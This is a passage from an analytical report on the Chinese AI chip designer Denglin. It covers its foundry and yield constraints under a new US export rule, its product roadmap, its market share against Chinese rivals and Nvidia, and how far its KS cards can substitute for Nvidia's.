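where $A$ is the chip's area in square centimetres and $D$ the number of flaws per square centimetre. Suppose $D$ is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration and not an estimate for SMIC. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 640 chips of 100 mm², of which 82%, or some 520, would work. It has room for only about 90 chips of 600 mm², and just 30% of those would work, leaving 27. The chip is six times as large, and the wafer produces about a nineteenth as many good ones.

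The real loss is smaller, because designers can switch off the damaged part of a chip and sell the rest at a lower specification. 郑's supply-chain source says this is common practice, and that Chinese advanced lines already do well on small chips but need more time to improve on large ones. Products that combine two large chips in one package use wafers even faster. If Denglin builds its cards from several small chips, it would suffer less from poor yields than most rivals.

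Denglin's orders would be tiny in any case. At its early 2026 pace, the company sells about 30,000 KS cards a year. Even if each card used one 600 mm² chip at the yield above, that would take about 1,100 wafers a year, or fewer than 100 a month. SMIC's total monthly capacity is equivalent to roughly 500,000 wafers of this size, though only a small part of it can make advanced chips. A foundry could therefore fit Denglin's orders into a small gap in its schedule, but it would also lose very little by turning them away.

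Much larger companies are ahead of Denglin in the queue for foundry capacity. The supply-chain source expects Huawei's Ascend processors to make up the largest share of Chinese AI chips delivered in 2027, followed by those of T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, with the rest divided among many firms. The November rule may also lengthen the queue. Chinese internet and AI companies had planned or deployed close to 100,000 advanced Nvidia processors in training clusters abroad, according to 郑, and some have since paused or changed those projects. If they buy Chinese chips instead, larger designers will place more orders with the foundries Denglin needs.

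### What moving a chip to another foundry involves

Designers lay out a chip to fit one foundry's process design kit, the rules and measurements for that foundry's transistors and wiring. Moving from TSMC or Samsung to SMIC therefore means changing the layout, making new masks (the master patterns for printing the circuits), waiting for a trial batch, and asking customers to test the result. The Shenzhen product director told 郑 that this often takes months and adds cost.

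Denglin would have to do this work while finishing its next generation of chips. 金融界 reports that it has 172 research staff, nearly 70% of its workforce, which is a small team for two large projects. Denglin would also have to pay for masks and trial wafers long before it earned anything from them, and it normally gives customers 30 days to pay, or up to 90 days for its main customers.

### What this means for deliveries of the KS cards

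How much of this affects Denglin depends on where its foundry is, which process the foundry uses and whether BIS has classified the chips.

| Source of the KS chips | Effect of the November rule | Likely deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry in China | little direct effect | continue, within Denglin's share of scarce wafers |
| Abroad, at 16/14 nm or below, found uncontrolled by BIS | foundry can go on making them | continue, but each new chip needs its own ruling |
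| Abroad, at 16/14 nm or below, without such a ruling | foundry needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse | stop once stock runs out, until Denglin gets a ruling or a Chinese version |
| Abroad, on an older process | presumption does not apply | continue |

A mixture is possible as well. BIS could clear the chip in the KS20 and restrict a larger one.

The third case would be serious because Denglin would lose its foundry in mid-November and get no Chinese wafers until mid-2027, when Lin expects new capacity to start arriving. Denglin sold about 2,560 KS cards a month in early 2026, so keeping up that pace for eight months would take a stock of some 20,000, more than the 16,646 it sold from the line's launch to the end of April. It was short of cash before its listing and would have struggled to build such a large stock, although it could have bought some chips ahead of the rule.

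Jiang Han, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal, told 北京商报 before the rule appeared that competition among AI chip suppliers would depend mainly on reliable delivery. A company whose five largest customers provide most of its revenue could lose a customer it cannot easily replace if it is unable to supply cards for a few months.

### Minsky IV

Denglin plans to release the next generation of its architecture, Minsky IV, in two versions. The first is due in December 2026 and, according to RFID世界网, keeps LPDDR memory. It therefore avoids the controls on HBM and the packaging needed to attach HBM to a processor, but it still needs a foundry. If a foundry abroad makes it on a process at 16/14 nanometres or below, the new chip needs its own BIS ruling or a licence, and an existing classification for a KS chip would not cover it.

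A December release would not show that Denglin has solved its supply problem, because the company could present samples made before the rule and still lack a way to produce the chip in volume. The KS cards went on sale the year after their architecture appeared, so large sales of the first Minsky IV would probably not come until 2027, when advanced chipmaking capacity in China will be scarcest.

The second version, due in the second half of 2027, looks much harder to deliver. Denglin intends it for public clouds and large computing centres, and expects to use HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, or "other advanced memory". A foreign foundry would need a licence to ship the processor, and the memory needs one too. Even with both licences, Denglin might find no HBM3e to buy. Lin told 郑 that Nvidia and foreign cloud companies had already booked nearly all of foreign manufacturers' 2027 output.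 Lin considers HBM a tighter bottleneck for Chinese AI chips than advanced manufacturing.

That leaves a version made entirely in China, with memory from a domestic supplier such as CXMT. Packaging would probably be the easiest part. JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, has raised its 2026 investment plan from RMB 11 billion to RMB 18.2 billion, mostly for advanced packaging. New Chinese foundry capacity should also begin to arrive in the same half-year as the planned release. But Denglin would have to compete with Huawei and Alibaba for advanced wafers and scarce memory at the same time, so the 2027 date looks optimistic.

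## How does Denglin compare with its Chinese rivals, and could it replace Nvidia?

Denglin is small even among the Chinese chip designers competing for the same wafers. 智通財經's *Tianshu Zhixin was the first to break through* (2025) names Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX as what the industry calls the "Four Little GPUs". All four went public in December 2025 or January 2026. Denglin followed ten months later, becoming the third GPU maker to list in Hong Kong, after Biren and Iluvatar, according to 东方财富网's *登临科技登陆港交所 国内AI GPGPU市场排名第三* (2026).

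| | Denglin | Biren | Iluvatar CoreX | MetaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue 2025 (RMB million) | 171 | roughly 1,000 | under 1,500 | about 1,600 |
| Revenue 2024 (RMB million) | 83 | 337 | 540 | 743 |
| Net result 2024 (RMB million) | −297 | −1,538 | −892 | −1,409 |
| Main products | KS cards | BR106 and BR166 | TianGai (training), ZhiKai (inference) | C500 and C600 |
| Memory | LPDDR | HBM | HBM | HBM |
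| Main customers | companies' private servers | large computing centres, telecoms operators | computing centres, companies in many industries | large computing centres |
| Listing | Hong Kong, November 2026 | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Shanghai, December 2025 |
| Entity List | not known to be on it | since October 2023 | not known to be on it | not known to be on it |

The rivals' 2025 revenues are estimates. 杨 puts MetaX and Biren on the order of RMB 1 billion. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which supplied the market data in Denglin's prospectus, ranks Chinese GPGPU suppliers without naming them, and 金融界 gives the top three as RMB 3.1 billion, 1.6 billion and 1.5 billion. The second is probably MetaX. Biren and Iluvatar presumably rank below third, which would put each under RMB 1.5 billion.

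Denglin is smaller than Hygon and Moore Threads. Hygon, which also makes server processors, had revenue of RMB 14.4 billion in 2025 and a profit of RMB 2.5 billion, 北京商报 reports. Moore Threads had revenue of RMB 1.5 billion that year and lost RMB 1.0 billion. But its revenue in 2024 was only RMB 438 million, according to *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功*, a broker's note on the sector from December 2025. Denglin passed RMB 500 million in the first nine months of 2026, so by revenue it is roughly two years behind Moore Threads. Its gross margin is also lower, at 50.9% in early 2026 compared with 70.7% for Moore Threads in 2024.

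Denglin has also spent far less. 杨 puts its total funding before the listing at about RMB 1.5 billion, roughly what Biren, a larger company, lost in 2024 alone. Biren's accumulated losses reached US$890 million, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Biren targets Hong Kong's first GPU listing after US$890M losses*. Biren then sought to raise up to US$624 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier GPU maker Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*, while Denglin raised about US$180 million. Longport reports that Biren wanted the money mainly for its next chips, the BR20X and BR30X, and had more than RMB 2 billion in potential orders.

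Denglin differs from these rivals more clearly in its choice of memory than in its size. All three rivals use HBM and pursue large computing centres, so for now Denglin competes with them less often than the shared label "GPU maker" suggests. That will change if the second version of Minsky IV uses HBM, because Denglin would then be selling a first-generation product to buyers its rivals have served for years.

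Until November, Denglin also had a legal advantage over Biren, because companies outside the Entity List could still order from foreign foundries on ordinary terms. The new rule removed much of that advantage for chips at 16/14 nanometres and below, but not for chips made on older processes.

### What third place means

Denglin's claim to be third comes from Frost & Sullivan's ranking of the "enterprise AI GPGPU market", which covers GPGPUs sold to companies and institutions but not those sold to public clouds. The table compares that category with wider ones. The public cloud shares and Denglin's small shares are calculated from revenues reported by 金融界.

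| Market in China, 2025 | Size (RMB billion) | Nvidia | AMD | All others | Denglin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI GPGPUs | 11.8 | 83.1% | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Public-cloud AI GPGPUs | 111.8 | about 82% | about 9% | about 9% | none counted |
| All GPGPUs | 123.6 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 0.09% |
| All AI computing chips | 208.8 | 48.5% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 0.06% |

Nvidia and AMD together hold 95.4% of the enterprise category, according to 钛媒体's *本周新增登临科技、宏芯宇2家境外上市备案企业* (2026), so Denglin, in third place, leads only the companies that share the remaining 4.6%. Its RMB 116 million is about an 85th of Nvidia's RMB 9.8 billion. (东方财富网 prints Nvidia's figure as RMB 980 million, which cannot be right because Nvidia has 83% of the total.) Two more Chinese companies follow with 0.9% and 0.8%. The gap between third and fourth place is therefore around RMB 10 million, or fewer than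 a thousand KS cards at their 2025 price, so one order could have changed the ranking.

The category also suits Denglin unusually well. Its RMB 116 million equals its entire card revenue for 2025, so Frost & Sullivan evidently counted every card it sold as enterprise AI, including those for smart cities and schools. If a rival sells mostly to public clouds, the category leaves out most of its sales. Hygon and Moore Threads each had more than ten times Denglin's GPGPU sales by value, if 北京商报 has correctly matched the companies to Frost & Sullivan's code letters.

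GPGPUs also account for only 59.2% of spending on AI chips in China. The rest goes to other designs, including Huawei's Ascend processors and Cambricon's chips, which many Chinese buyers would consider first to replace Nvidia's.

Denglin's market share looks somewhat larger by number of chips than by revenue. China bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, half of them GPGPUs, and Denglin's 12,144 cards were about 0.6% of that half. Its cards sold for RMB 9,500 on average, while the average GPGPU cost about RMB 62,000.

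Companies applying to list in Hong Kong usually pay for the industry figures in their prospectuses. Another Chinese AI hardware company said in a 2026 draft prospectus that it paid Frost & Sullivan RMB 600,000 for a report based on published data and industry interviews. Denglin presumably had a similar arrangement. The revenue figures may still be accurate, and they show Nvidia dominating, which doesn't flatter the client. But a client has good reason to prefer a category in which it ranks third to one in which it ranks somewhere in the top ten.

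### Why Chinese buyers want substitutes

Nvidia's sales in China depend on both the US and Chinese governments. Washington began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, which made it possible to export a much stronger chip, the H200, to China. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves, and the buyer must screen remote users. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

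A US export licence does not guarantee a sale. Press reports that same month said Chinese customs officers had held back H200s, and that Beijing then approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. Either government can therefore block an Nvidia order, and that uncertainty gives Chinese buyers a reason to have a domestic supplier even when Nvidia's chip is better.

Nvidia's H200 is better than Denglin's KS cards by a wide margin. It reads its memory at 4,800 GB/s, nearly six times the KS peak, and has about three and a half times the 8-bit arithmetic. The broker's note lists Huawei's Ascend 910B at 256 TFLOPS, an eighth of the H200's 1,979. This exaggerates the gap, because the Nvidia figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. Without it, the H200 reaches about 990 TFLOPS, and the Huawei chip has about a quarter of that. The top KS card has a higher peak than the 910B, at 280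 TFLOPS, but that doesn't make it the better chip for large models.

Beijing has also pushed demand towards Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. A RMB 344 billion national fund set up in 2024 invests in the chip industry, and some local governments subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes a battle for "computing sovereignty" and points to Eastern Data Western Compute, a state programme that builds data centres in western China to serve the east.

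Most of this money goes to large computing centres, where Denglin barely sells. It gains more from buyers who must or prefer to buy domestic equipment for their own servers, but substitution has gone less far in that market. Companies other than Nvidia and AMD had about 9% of the public-cloud GPGPU market in 2025 but only 4.6% of the enterprise market. The lower share may leave Denglin room to grow, or it may mean that private companies usually buy Nvidia cards when they can still get them.

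Nvidia's share of revenue from all AI chips in China fell from 48.5% in 2025 to 37.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界. Its revenue there would still have risen if the market grew by more than about 29%. The figures do not separate H20s from H200s or other models.

Denglin can have taken very little of the lost share. At the 2025 size of the market, 10.8 percentage points are worth about RMB 22.5 billion a year, more than thirty times Denglin's annual sales at its 2026 pace.

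### The growth forecast after the November rule

Denglin's prospectus forecasts that the enterprise market will grow by 61.3% a year from 2026 to 2030, reaching RMB 108.5 billion, and the public-cloud market by 40.5%, reaching RMB 494.2 billion. These rates start from 2026, and the size of the enterprise market that the forecast assumes for that year follows from them:

$$\frac{108.5}{1.613^4} \approx 16.0\ \text{billion}$$

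That is 36% more than in 2025. So the forecast has growth slowing sharply in 2026, from an average of 58.1% over the previous four years, and then staying above 60% for four years in a row. Most of the forecast growth therefore comes in the later years, which are the hardest to predict. Measured from 2025, the enterprise rate is about 56% a year and the public-cloud rate about 35%.

Denglin's market share may have more than doubled. If cards made up the same proportion of its revenue in the first nine months as in January to April, it sold about RMB 416 million of them by the end of September. That is 2.6% of the RMB 16.0 billion that Frost & Sullivan predicted for the whole year's market. Real demand may have been higher, which would make Denglin's share smaller.

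The prospectus attributes the faster enterprise growth partly to export controls, which Denglin argues have less effect on products for companies' own servers. That argument was reasonable when Denglin made it, because a modest inference chip could pass export-control tests that a training chip failed.

The November rule undermines it for any Denglin chip made abroad at 16/14 nanometres or below, whoever the buyer is. Nvidia is an approved designer, so the presumption does not stop it from selling an equally weak chip from the same foundry.

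Even where the argument holds, it also favours Nvidia. In August 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card cut down for China, at RMB 16,499, almost the same as the average KS price in early 2026. Its 24 GB of memory has a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s, well above the KS peak. But the card draws up to 575 W and has much less memory than the largest KS cards, and its licence terms forbid most use in data centres. It probably costs more now, because memory prices have risen since the launch. Still, a small office that wants a chatbot can compare the two, and it has less need for Denglin when such Nvidia cards are easier to buy.

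Frost & Sullivan's forecasts also rest on assumptions. In the other company's prospectus, the firm assumes that the social, economic and political environment will probably remain stable. If it assumed the same for Denglin in October, the assumption no longer held about three weeks later.

### How much work it takes to leave Nvidia

Compatibility with CUDA reduces the work of switching from Nvidia, but how much depends on what the customer runs. A company that serves a well-known model through vLLM or PyTorch has little to rewrite, because the chip designer has already adapted those programs to its hardware. A company with its own CUDA code must recompile it, check that the results still match, and tune the parts that have slowed down. Code that relies on Nvidia's closed libraries, or on instructions specific to Nvidia's chips, may need rewriting unless Denglin offers an equivalent.

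Denglin's slides show that it has built much of this. Programmers write for a CUDA layer called dlCU, and the company lists a debugger, a profiler for finding slow code and compatible versions of computing libraries. The list does not show how complete each component is. Most of Denglin's customers run finished models, which is the easiest case, so imperfect compatibility hurts Denglin less than it would hurt a company selling training chips.

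The claim does little to set Denglin apart from its Chinese rivals. A promotional article on Barchart says Iluvatar's customers can switch almost "out-of-the-box", with minimal changes to their code, and the broker's note says MetaX's software is compatible with the mainstream platforms. A customer that keeps its code in CUDA so that it can switch easily from Nvidia to Denglin can also switch just as easily to Iluvatar later, or back to Nvidia.

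Independent speed tests would be better evidence than any of these promises. In 2022, Biren ran an earlier chip, the BR104, through MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which all companies run the same models under the same rules. The performance figures in coverage of Denglin's listing come from Denglin, as does the announcement of its DeepSeek test, which Lucia cites. A buyer would want to know how many tokens per second a KS card produces on a named model with a stated number of users, and its measured power use.

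Sales are indirect evidence that the software works. Customers bought more than 10,000 KS cards in four months, and Peddie reports 123 customers to date. But many of them are integrators and equipment makers that expect to resell the cards in systems they build for others. Repeat orders over the next year would be better evidence that the final users are satisfied.

### What analysts have said

The analysts who write about Denglin itself are cautiously positive. Blackwood thinks its low-power cards and local technical support suit its customers, who must pay for server changes, software migration and years of maintenance as well as the cards. She warns investors to separate repeat sales of processors from one-off engineering contracts. The warning is fair, because licensing contributed so much to Denglin's first adjusted profit. Peddie thinks the customer base has become somewhat more diverse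 but is still substantially concentrated. He expects memory bandwidth, software compatibility and dependable deliveries to decide whether the next products succeed, and names Cambricon and Nvidia among the competitors Denglin would face in larger data centres.

Other comments concern the whole industry and do not support Denglin in particular. Jiang Han's comment to 北京商报 about reliable delivery applied to every AI chip supplier, as did the observation that AI agents were driving up demand for computing. The broker's note rates the electronics sector as likely to outperform the market, but it appeared eleven months before Denglin's shares began trading. A boom in Chinese AI chips could easily enrich Huawei and Hygon without helping Denglin.

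### Where a Denglin card could take Nvidia's place

The KS is more competitive on price than its specifications suggest. Press reports in 2025 put the H20 at US$12,000 to 15,000, or about RMB 80,000 to 100,000. At the average price in early 2026, five KS cards would cost RMB 81,000. If all five were the top version, their combined memory bandwidth would be slightly higher than one H20's. They would draw up to 650 W, compared with the H20's 400 W. If an AI model fits on one card, each card can run its own copy without splitting the work between cards.

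The comparison makes Denglin look better than it should, because the average price includes small cards such as the KS20, and the top card surely costs more than that average. The comparison also doesn't hold for an AI model too large for one card, because the five cards would have to pass intermediate results to each other, causing a delay that a single chip with fast memory avoids.

Denglin can plausibly replace Nvidia at companies that run small or medium-sized models for their own staff, or inspect products by camera, and that value low power use or a Chinese supplier. It can't replace Nvidia in training large models, or in the public clouds that buy nine-tenths of China's GPGPUs. Even in its own segment, Denglin would need to sell about 600,000 KS cards a year, twenty times its early 2026 pace, to match Nvidia's 2025 revenue.
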